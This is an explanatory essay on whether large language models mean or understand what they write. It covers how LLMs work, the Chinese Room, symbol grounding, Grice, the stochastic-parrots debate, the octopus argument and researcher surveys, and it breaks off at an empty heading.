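# Do large language models mean or understand what they write?

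## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. They answer questions, translate, write working software and converse on almost any subject, and most of that ability comes from training on text. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system means or understands anything it writes. The disagreement predates LLMs. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that following rules for symbols is not enough to understand them. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could connect with the world.

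People disagree partly about language models themselves and partly about the words "mean" and "understand". Telling these disagreements apart requires a rough idea of how the models work.

### From text to prediction

An LLM is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a "weight" on each connection between them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how an LLM processes text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, which at this point is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through the layers, and at each one a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, drawing more on the relevant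 ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". After the last layer, the network scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would fit as the next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a language model is given the text "Madrid is the capital of" and only three possible next tokens get scores high enough to matter: "Spain" gets 5, "the" gets 3 and "fashion" gets 1 (these numbers are invented). The usual formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 86.7% for "Spain", 11.7% for "the" and 1.6% for "fashion".

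During training, the true next token is already in the text. If it is "Spain", the network's error, or "loss", is the negative logarithm of 0.867, about 0.14. If the text had continued with "the" instead, the loss would have been about 2.14. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more text. The procedure contains no rules about cities or countries, so if the weights come to encode facts about Spain, it is because encoding them lowered the loss.

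This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with more quiz questions. To make a chatbot, developers train the same network further, which is called fine-tuning. They use examples of requests with good responses, then have people rank alternative responses and adjust the weights to favour the ones that rank highly. In another stage, the most advanced models learn to write out intermediate steps before an answer. When someone uses the finished model, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

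Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that an LLM "just predicts the next word" and looking no further. They point out that fine-tuning optimises the network for things other than prediction, and that the task that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. This rebuts one quick argument that LLMs don't understand, but it leaves the question open, since a system could do much more than predict words and still understand none of them.

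Many current models take images and sound as well as text, so the phrase "trained on text alone" does not describe them accurately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which ordinary computer code, the "harness", calls the model in a loop, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results. A system like this can delete a file and then fail to open it. But the model receives the error mostly as more text, and the error changes the model's weights only if developers later train on records of such episodes.

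A model trained on text alone is either one stage in the making of today's systems or an idealised case. Much of the philosophical argument is still about the idealised case. If text is enough for meaning, a model does not need cameras or tools to mean what it writes. If text is not enough, the next question is exactly what cameras and tools must add.

### One sentence, three questions

Suppose a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The *form* of the sentence is its observable side, the thirty characters on a screen or the sounds if somebody reads it aloud. Its *conventional meaning* is what it means in English whoever uses it, that a certain city is the capital of a certain country. A *communicative intention* is what a particular speaker wants to get across to an audience by saying it. With the same conventional meaning, a guide might use the sentence to explain to a tourist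 why the street is full of embassies, and a teacher might use it to correct a pupil who has written "Barcelona". *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, here between "Madrid" and the city. Form alone doesn't determine reference, since "Madrid" can also refer to a place in Iowa.

With those terms in hand, "does it understand?" splits into three questions.

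- Does the output mean anything? A road atlas can carry the same sentence, and the sentence means something there although an atlas has no thoughts. Philosophers call this derived meaning, because the print has it only through the people who use and interpret it. Someone who says that an LLM's sentences are meaningful may be claiming no more for them than this.
- Are the model's internal states about Madrid? When the network processes the word, a pattern of numbers arises in its layers. That pattern might be about the city, or it might only track which other words "Madrid" tends to appear with.
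- Does the system understand the sentence?

People can also say something meaningful, and even be thinking about its subject, without understanding what they say. A tourist in Taipei might read the Mandarin for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" off a phonetic card, believing that it asks for the bill. Her sentence is meaningful, and she may even be thinking about Madrid because she flies there tomorrow, but she does not understand what she has said. A successful argument that an LLM's words have meaning, or that its internal states are about things, could therefore leave open whether it understands what it writes.

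That last question is also the vaguest. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the problem that nobody can say what LLMs understand without first considering what understanding is. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose making the question more precise by asking "Does S understand T?" and specifying both S and T. S could be LLMs in general, one trained model with its weights frozen, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. T could be the meanings of words, English syntax, or something else. A "yes" for one pair doesn't guarantee a "yes" for another.

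Once the letters are filled in, the verb "understands" still has to be explained. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of account. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of the subject are related, while on an ability-based account it depends on what the system can do.

They illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION computes the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who judges by how the programs work will favor EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends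 on time and the table does not. These two people can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands better.

Chen and colleagues add two conditions that some people impose on either kind of account. One is that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right sort of history, for instance through causal contact with the subject. The other is that the system must have conscious experience. No test score will persuade someone who requires experience, so it saves time to find out early whether they do.

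### A map of the positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, provides the most useful guide to the debate about meaning. He divides meaning into two parts. *Inferential semantics* covers relations between expressions, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. *Referential semantics* covers relations between expressions and the world, such as the connection between "car" and cars. Søgaard then asks four yes-or-no questions. Does an LLM have inferential semantics? Does it have referential semantics because of something inside it? Does it have referential semantics because of something outside it? Do only chatbots get referential semantics from an outside source?

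Four such yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, or twelve if the last two cannot both be answered yes. Søgaard finds that only five combinations have had defenders, and he argues for a sixth.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No | None |
| Inferential semantics only | Yes | No | None |
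| Internal structure | Yes | Yes | A world model inside the LLM |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Causal links to human language users |
| Chatbots only | Yes | For chatbots | Feedback from people during fine-tuning |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | World model and causal links together |

Searle and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller belong in the top row. They start from the premises that the training task concerns only which forms follow which, and that nothing in the network specifies what things its numbers stand for. Defenders of "inferential semantics only" accept that a model learns how words bear on one another, but deny that this connects the words to objects.

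The internal-structure view depends on the idea of a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged and that the system uses to produce its output. The pattern of distances among many vectors has to match the pattern of relations among the things in that part of the world, much as someone can match an unlabelled chart to a coastline by its shape. No single vector has to resemble anything.

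On the communicative-chains view, words refer the way personal names do. "James" refers to James because somebody once gave him the name and others picked it up, regardless of what any of them believe about him. An LLM trained on people's writing would be a late link in many such chains. Defenders of the chatbots-only view think that exposure to text is too weak a link, and that reference begins when people respond to the model's output. Søgaard himself proposes that both internal structure and communicative chains can fix reference, and that their roles vary by word, with colour words depending mainly on internal structure and proper names mainly on chains.

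Søgaard's map groups together positions that do not all answer the same question. He notes that "having semantics" can be a claim about a system's words, its internal states or its understanding, but he assumes that producing and understanding language draw on the same capacities, and he puts all the positions under one heading, "semantic understanding". The internal-structure view is most naturally a claim about the model's states. The communicative-chains view is most plausible as a claim about the words the model produces, and one can hold it without believing that anything in the machine understands them. Søgaard concedes in a note that two of the writers he lists under that view, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, are arguably agnostic about understanding.

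### How researchers divide

The best-known survey of opinion is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which polled people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The results come from 327 respondents who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

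One survey statement was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when the model also had images or sensor data. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how far a model understands. Some respondents apparently believed both that a model could learn to understand from text and that nobody could establish this from the text it produces. These beliefs are consistent if understanding depends on what happens inside the model.

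The even split deserves less weight than it usually gets. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so people with the same view of the models may have answered differently. The statement was also about what some possible model *could* do, not about any existing system. Agreement varied by region and gender, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men compared with 37% of women. People in the United States made up 58% of the sample but only about 35% of the membership of the field's professional association.

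A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), was about intelligence rather than understanding. It collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, from neuroscientists and cognitive scientists as well as NLP researchers. Only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, but one can consistently hold that a system understands English and is not intelligent. Respondents most often tied intelligence to generalization, adaptability and reasoning, each chosen by more than 80%, while 57% counted language understanding as relevant.

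Højer and colleagues asked which qualities current systems lack, and 36% of respondents ticked language understanding. The researchers read this as a shift since the even split of 2022, but the inference is shaky because the new question was about existing systems and went to a different mix of people. Leaving a box blank is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks systems have the quality. In the same list, 47% did not tick embodiment, though hardly any of them can have thought that ChatGPT has a body.

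No consensus has formed since. Van Duijn and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write, and they still cite the 2022 figure for the split. Language scientists have been having a related argument in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about what LLMs can teach linguistics. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald published an optimistic article there in 2025, and the journal followed it in 2026 with a special issue of responses. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), these include a critique by Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, who argue that probabilities from a machine are not enough to explain how people predict words.

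Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, is more favorable to the view that models understand. He had people judge sentences written by other participants and by ChatGPT. Their ratings of how meaningful the sentences were did not differ reliably between the two sources, and they could not reliably tell which sentences a person had written. On an ability-based account, this is some evidence of understanding, though of a narrow ability. On a model-based account, it is the kind of result LOOK-UP might have produced, and the next step would be to examine how ChatGPT produced its sentences.

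## Why do some philosophers say that language passes meaning on but does not create it?

On one long-standing view, language is a medium for thought. People have thoughts first and then use words to express them, and the words have no meaning beyond what writers and readers give them. If that is right, an LLM's fluency has no bearing on whether it means what it writes, because fluency only makes it a better medium.

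1. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves.
2. They get meaning because agents use them to express thoughts.
3. An LLM reproduces the patterns that the marks form, and has no thoughts to express.
4. So any meaning in its text comes from the people who wrote its training data and the people who read its output.

Almost everyone accepts step 1 for single words. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and nothing about the four letters favours either meaning. But for the argument to work, it also has to be true that a trillion words, arranged as people arrange them, have no more meaning in themselves than one word does. Anyone who thinks that relations between words are part of meaning will deny that. Step 2 works only if thoughts have meaning without help from language. Otherwise, it explains the meaning of words by thoughts whose own meaning depends on language. Step 3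 combines the engineering fact that a text-only model trains on patterns of marks with the claim that the trained model has no thoughts. That second claim is about minds, and the training procedure doesn't settle it.

### Meaning as a speaker's intention

The best-known defence of step 2 comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In his 1957 article "Meaning" he set aside the sense in which spots mean measles, where one thing is a sign of another, and asked what it takes for a person to mean something. He answered that the speaker intends an audience to believe something, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention.

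Grice compared two ways of letting a man know that his wife is too familiar with another man. If a friend shows him a photograph of the two together, he will draw the conclusion whatever he thinks the friend intends. But if the friend draws a picture of the same scene, he learns nothing from it unless he realises that the friend is trying to inform him. Grice held that the friend means something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

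Grice then suggested, tentatively, that what a sentence means in a language is what people generally intend to achieve by using it. Someone could accept this as an account of how English sentences got their meanings and still think they now have those meanings whoever or whatever produces them, which is a separate dispute. But for an LLM itself to mean something in Grice's sense, it would need intentions about what its readers will believe.

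### The Chinese Room

Grice's account leaves open whether a computer could have such intentions. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tried to show that no computer could have them just by running a program. His target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer "no", although the story doesn't say, because it had a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story.

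In a 1980 paper, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story involves a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either. It has syntax, or rules about shapes, but no semantics, or meaning. He argues that any meaning its symbols seem to have exists only in the heads of its programmers and users, which is step 4 of the argument.

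Searle's room could also run an LLM. Given the weights on paper and enough centuries, Searle could do the multiplications by hand and copy out the chosen token. Schank's group knew what restaurants are when they wrote their script, whereas nobody writes an LLM's weights, but this difference would not help Searle understand any more Chinese.

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, was that Searle is only a component, like a processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

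This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects objections to that assumption. Jack Copeland points out that modules in the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the fielder may be unable to solve them himself. David Cole imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answerer has different memories and opinions from the Korean one and denies knowing Korean. None of those opinions would be Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

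Searle reasonably replies that the only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is what's in dispute. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the room as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. That seems right. The room doesn't prove that nothing in it understands, but anyone who thinks something does needs a reason beyond the quality of the answers.

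According to the *robot reply*, a computer placed in a robot with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Some of the symbols he handed back would move the robot's legs, but he would never know it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted Searle's original argument but rejected this extension of it. Fodor said that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong link between symbols and the world, but that this does not make every other link wrong. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right.

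Searle thought that machines could think, since brains were machines, and that something built from other materials might think if it had the same causal powers. But he thought that simulating a brain would not be enough. He argued that if a man opened and closed valves in water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons, neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that our intuitions are unreliable for systems this complex. They agreed that the original room understands nothing, but they thought this was because it follows rules for symbols, whereas brains transform vectors. An LLM also transforms vectors, so by their reasoning it has a better claim to understanding than Schank's program.

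### The Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary

In a 1990 paper, Harnad treated the Chinese room as a problem to solve, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, when their apparent meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, a loop that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call the symbolic "merry-go-round" in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. An adult who already speaks English might eventually work out what the characters mean, as scholars have deciphered dead languages, because she knows what people tend to write about. Harnad's harder case, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) restates, is learning Chinese this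 way as a *first* language.

A toy dictionary might define "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "lukewarm" as "between hot and cold". Someone who knows "not" and "between", and has learned "hot" by touching a stove, can work out the other two words. Someone who has never felt heat or cold can go back and forth between the definitions for ever without learning what "hot" or "cold" means. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, uses graph theory to study how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions.

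Harnad proposed that a system's elementary symbols should name categories it can pick out with its senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he wanted these symbols to be based on two kinds of non-symbolic representation: "iconic" ones, which preserve the form of sensory input, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. The remaining words could then come from combining the elementary ones. So Harnad thought that language passes meaning on, provided the receiver already has some. He came to think that a full test of meaning would need a robot.

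An LLM trained only on text is like the reader who has never touched the stove. Harnad originally posed his problem about symbols, and an LLM computes with vectors, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* notes that several writers extend the problem to other kinds of representation.

### Original and derived meaning

Searle and Harnad both rely on a contrast between the derived meaning of a printed page and *original* meaning, which a state has independently of anyone's interpretation. Thoughts are the standard example. A hiker's thought that it will rain is about rain even if nobody interprets it.

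The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that the difference goes deep. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama and uses it to accept a local coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, the state the machine enters when a coin drops means "quarter", and the Panamanian coin would trigger it by mistake. In Panama, the machine is unchanged inside but has a different job, so the same state means the local coin, and a quarter triggers it by mistake.

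Most people will agree, and add that a drinks machine has only derived meaning. Dennett's next case is a robot that somebody builds to protect his body while he hibernates for centuries. The robot has to find energy, deal with rivals and make plans that its designer could not foresee, but all its purposes derive from his. Dennett argued that people are in the same position, because natural selection shaped their brains as a means of preserving genes. If borrowed purposes rule out original meaning for the robot, they also rule it out for people.

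One reply is that natural selection doesn't interpret anything. A page that nobody could ever read would mean nothing, but the hiker would go on thinking about rain even if everyone else disappeared. The robot, however, would also go on tracking its rivals. The reply therefore keeps the contrast between pages and thoughts, but it has to allow that an artefact's states could have meaning in the way thoughts do. Training might do for a network what natural selection did for brains, and the fact that people built the network isn't enough to rule that out.

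### Words are not parcels

The word "medium" suggests transport, and so do many English phrases about talking. People speak of putting ideas into words, getting them across and finding a speech empty. In 1979 the linguist Michael Reddy named this picture the conduit metaphor. He argued that it misleads because listeners and readers receive only sounds or marks, and build their own thoughts from these and what they already know.

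Reddy imagined people living on walled-off plots of land, able to exchange only drawings. One of them, whose plot is full of leaves, draws a rake. A neighbour on stony ground follows the drawing, adapts it, and makes a tool for shifting rocks. The drawing was useful, but the neighbour never received a rake. Reddy concluded that libraries hold only marks, and that ideas last as long as people can still rebuild them from those marks.

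This changes how to read step 4. If no text contains thoughts, an LLM's text can't lack something that human text contains. A human author differs from an LLM, if at all, in having had a thought, which the reader may reconstruct correctly or incorrectly. With an LLM, there may be no such thought for the reader to get wrong, but the reader can still end up with false beliefs about the world.

### Parrots

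*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), relies on a similar account of communication. People in conversation share background knowledge, know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person has in mind. Readers do the same for an absent author, and just as readily when there is no author. On this account, readers supply the coherence they find in a language model's output. The paper describes the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

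Bender, Gebru and colleagues give an example of how readers can infer an intention that nobody had. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

The paper argues that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), who goes through the passage line by line, admits that this reason is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people sharing their thoughts with others. He answers that the data preserve the surface of this sharing but not the intent, so a model can train on it without acquiring the intent.

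At best this defends the claim that language models lack intent. To find out whether a network contains a model of the world or of its reader, we have to examine the network, whatever its training data were like. Salvaggio himself finds it hardest to accept that the network has no model of its reader, because developers tune chatbots to suit an imagined reader.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, narrowed the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2026 post called "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". According to the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she distinguishes language models from AI systems and says the systems do not count as parrots. The essay disputes her further claim that the phrase was meant as a warning against treating AI as human. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is also wary of grouping different technologies together, and argues that "AI" does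 not name a coherent set of them.

Mitchell's distinction raises the systems reply again. A chatbot with search and other tools is a language model plus other software, so even if the model only parrots text, that would not prove that the whole system understands nothing. Salvaggio thinks the additions change little, because even a live train timetable reaches the model as more text. Searle answered the robot reply in the same way, and Fodor's objection to that answer applies here too.

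Some AI executives have responded that people are stochastic parrots too. According to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender replies that people do reuse other people's phrases, but they do so because the phrases are meaningful to them, and with the intent to communicate. This may well be the difference between people and LLMs. But it restates the claim that LLMs have no thoughts to express, so it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that claim.

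### Libraries, and the trouble with new names

On a more generous version of the medium argument, an LLM's sentences are meaningful in the way that the sentences in a library are. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls LLMs a *cultural technology*, a means for people to draw on what others have written. Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and two co-authors argued for this view in *Science* in 2025. They compared large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and urged readers to stop thinking of them as intelligent agents. The obvious difficulty is that LLMs, unlike libraries, produce sentences that nobody has written before.

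Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how this view could account for new sentences by starting with simpler machines and working up to LLMs.

- A page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the mark comes from one that did.
- A program picks single words at random from a pile of books. Each word keeps its meaning, but if "Shakespeare was born in 1564" turns up by luck, the string is not a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the process connected the words.
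- A program takes a real sentence and swaps in a random name. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new, false and meaningful, because the program preserves the structure that held the original together.

These philosophers argue that an LLM preserves intelligibility. Preserving grammar would not be enough, since a sentence about serving fighter hair into the blackmail can be grammatical and still make no sense. Their rough test is whether the output would change with the input, and it seems safe to say that a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. A new sentence can therefore get the meanings of its words from old texts, and its coherence from the way people combined words in those texts, without the machine having a mind. This is a good answer to the objection that originality alone refutes the medium argument.

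Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. They also propose a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture from typed characters and names its parts. They assume that models can do this and leave systematic tests to others.

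The reference might still come from people at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rate answers during fine-tuning.* They conjecture that models without this training would do well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to meaning.
- *The developers*, whose general purpose might cover new cases, as a thermometer's maker covers temperatures that nobody has thought of. Then the same network would write meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot and not if another team built it to measure how probable sentences are.
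- *The user.* But a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- *The reader.* They think this the most promising, although readers can also make sense of letters that the wind has left in sand.

The Robespierre case is perhaps less troubling than they suggest. "Committee of Public Safety" inherits its reference in the ordinary way, and "Marion Starlight" could be short for the description in the surrounding phrases. Familiar words can describe something new, just as "top left corner" can pick out part of a new picture. We still need to explain why the new name goes with that description and keeps doing so in later answers.

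When a model makes up a new name that refers to something new, Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that thing. On a theory called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who finds this theory at all plausible should become more confident that LLMs have such states.

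Searle would not have been persuaded. Lederman and Mahowald support their view by quoting a 1979 article by the computer scientist John McCarthy about ascribing beliefs to machines. Searle quotes the same article's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs. He replies that a theory with that result refutes itself, and that whether something has a mind can't depend on who is looking. An interpretationist could answer that a thermostat is easy to explain without beliefs and an LLM is not. That answer excludes thermostats but keeps the theory Searle objected to.

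### Language that generates itself

Everyone discussed so far assumes that the words began with people who had something to say about the world. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz (2026) denies that language is a means of describing the world. He imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. He argues that LLMs have shown human language to be like the script on these tablets. A model has never seen red. It has only the position of "red" relative to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", with no meaning stored there, yet it can talk. Barenholtz concludes that language is "autogenerative", meaning that its function is to produce more language, along with imagery and coordinated action. He thinks this is the best explanation of how language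 works in people too.

If he is right, step 2 has things backwards, and there was never a stock of meanings for language to pass on. But the inference is weak. Someone with a long enough record of high tides at a harbour can predict the next one from the record alone, even though the record is regular because of the moon. Text may likewise be predictable because people were writing about a shared world. The example of the tablets supports the same objection, since Barenholtz grants that one might still ask what the symbols mean. In a comment on Barenholtz's essay, John Bishop raises a related objection on behalf of the linguist Roy Harris, that LLMs have uncovered the structure of an archive, which is what people left behind when they used language.

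Barenholtz does have good evidence for a narrower claim, that producing fluent language takes much less contact with the world than most people would have guessed. This undermines any argument that a person's or a machine's words must be grounded because they are fluent, but it doesn't show that people's words lack grounding.

### Does derived meaning rule out understanding?

Even if the medium argument works, and every sentence an LLM writes has only derived meaning, it doesn't follow that the LLM doesn't understand what it writes. The ink of a love letter has only derived meaning, but the person who wrote the letter understood it. A speaker can also understand words whose meaning comes from somebody else. When a court interpreter says "I never saw the knife", she is expressing the witness's thought, and she could not do her job without understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier,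 by contrast, produces meaningful text without understanding any of it.

The interpreter and the photocopier differ in what happens between input and output, and only step 3, the claim that an LLM has no thoughts, addresses that difference. Someone who accepts that claim hardly needs the rest of the argument to conclude that the LLM doesn't understand. But if the claim is rejected, the conclusion about derived meaning can be rejected too, since an LLM with thoughts might be expressing them. Lederman and Mahowald reserve "basic" meaning for the products of things with beliefs, desires and intentions, so calling an LLM's text merely derivative, in their terms, already assumes that the LLM has none.

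Independent support for step 3 has to come from Searle's room or Harnad's dictionary, and the dictionary supports it better, at least for models trained only on text. Searle's conclusion depends on an intuition about where understanding could be, and people who don't share that intuition have little reason to accept his conclusion. Harnad names something specific that a text-only model lacks, a link between some of its symbols and what they stand for. His argument would therefore fail if text alone could supply that link.

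## Can meaning be learned from text alone? The octopus argument

The dictionary in Harnad's problem contains only definitions. An LLM trains on more recipes, quarrels, repair manuals and court reports than anyone could read. Because people who live in the world wrote them, these texts might supply the link between words and things that a dictionary lacks. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no amount of text can supply it. Their paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won a prize at a leading computational linguistics conference. Most replies have been about its octopus argument.

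### Expressions and intentions

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, the set of pairs (e, i) such that a speaker can use the expression e to convey the communicative intention i. Most expressions occur in many pairs. A speaker can say "It's cold in here" to report the temperature, for example, or to get someone to shut the window. A listener understands an expression if she recovers from e the intention i that the speaker had.

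A related set, C, contains pairs (e, s), where s is the conventional meaning of e. A listener who knows English can get from "It's cold in here" to s. To get from s to i, she also needs to know about the window and the speaker. Bender and Koller don't think a text-only system could learn even C, because a conventional meaning still needs an interpretation that ties it to something outside language.

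Bender and Koller use these definitions to argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn which intentions or conventional meanings go with which expressions. Speakers' intentions are about things other than language, such as a window, a bank balance or an imaginary country. The system receives the expressions but never the intentions or meanings paired with them. Bender and Koller say that the argument holds a priori, for any network and any quantity of text.

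Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller object only to the training data. They accept that a machine could learn meaning if that data also gave some indication of what speakers were talking about.

### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English at first and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. After a long time, he can predict how B will answer. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

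At first A only wants to chat about her day. O has plenty of examples of such chat to draw on, and Bender and Koller grant that he may fool her, since small talk is mostly for company and only has to be coherent.

Next, A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't build one and report back. But the message resembles earlier ones to which B replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, that would be because she alone gave the reply its meaning.

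Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. Bender and Koller say O can't give a useful answer, because that would require him to connect the words with bears and sticks and to think of something new. A would then find out that she wasn't talking to B.

To get a sense of how O might do, Bender and Koller gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and printed its first five answers. One began "Take one stick and punch the bear" and then recommended running to the store. Another advised placing the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop". They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

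Bender later proposed a version without the octopus. In a passage quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2025), she asks people who can't read Thai to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand, with access to all its books except those that contain illustrations or writing in another language. This improves on the original in one way, because people have a better idea of their own abilities than of a hyper-intelligent octopus's. But relying on people's sense of their own abilities also makes it a worse guide to LLMs. Nobody has ever compared every sentence in a library with every other, so our sense of what we would learn from doing so is unreliable.

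### A program and a photograph

The octopus lacks many things at once. He has never seen a bear or handled a rope, and plenty of fluent English speakers would be no better at designing a catapult than he is. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases.

In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It never sees the programs' inputs or outputs, or the software that runs them. Then someone asks it to execute a program. A program's meaning is fairly clear because Bender and Koller can define it as the function from the program's inputs to its outputs, without guessing at a speaker's intentions.

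The second model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which text belongs with which photograph. Someone then shows the model a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous", and say that this is their point. Asking why the tests are unfair reveals what was missing from the training data. This argument is stronger for Java than for the dogs. If words are related to one another in roughly the way that things in photographs are, a learner might be able to match the text to the photographs without captions, but we would have to try it to find out. Today's models do answer questions about photographs, but they generally train on images paired with text, so they don't show whether a learner could manage without that pairing.

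### Lacking meaning and failing tests

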